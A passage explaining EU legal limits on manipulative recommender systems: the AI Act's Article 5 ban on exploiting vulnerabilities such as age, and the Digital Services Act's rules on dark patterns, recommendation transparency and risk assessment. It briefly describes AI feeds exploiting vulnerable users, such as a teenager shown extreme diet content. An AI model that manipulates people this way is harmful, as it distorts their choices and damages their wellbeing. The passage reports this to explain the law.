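Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This part doesn't require a purposeful technique. It could protect a 14-year-old whose feed fills with extreme diets. It might not help the recently widowed man in the earlier example, because the law doesn't list grief and covers lasting vulnerabilities much better than temporary ones.

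The Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold, but Article 25 applies more easily to buttons and pop-ups than to ranking. Its examples include making one option more prominent than another, repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The article also does not apply to practices that the EU's consumer and data protection laws already cover.

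Other parts of the Digital Services Act deal with ranking directly. Platforms must explain the main factors that determine their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one version of those recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to mental wellbeing. A company that learned its feed was harming teenagers and did nothing could break that rule even if nobody proved the feed was manipulative.
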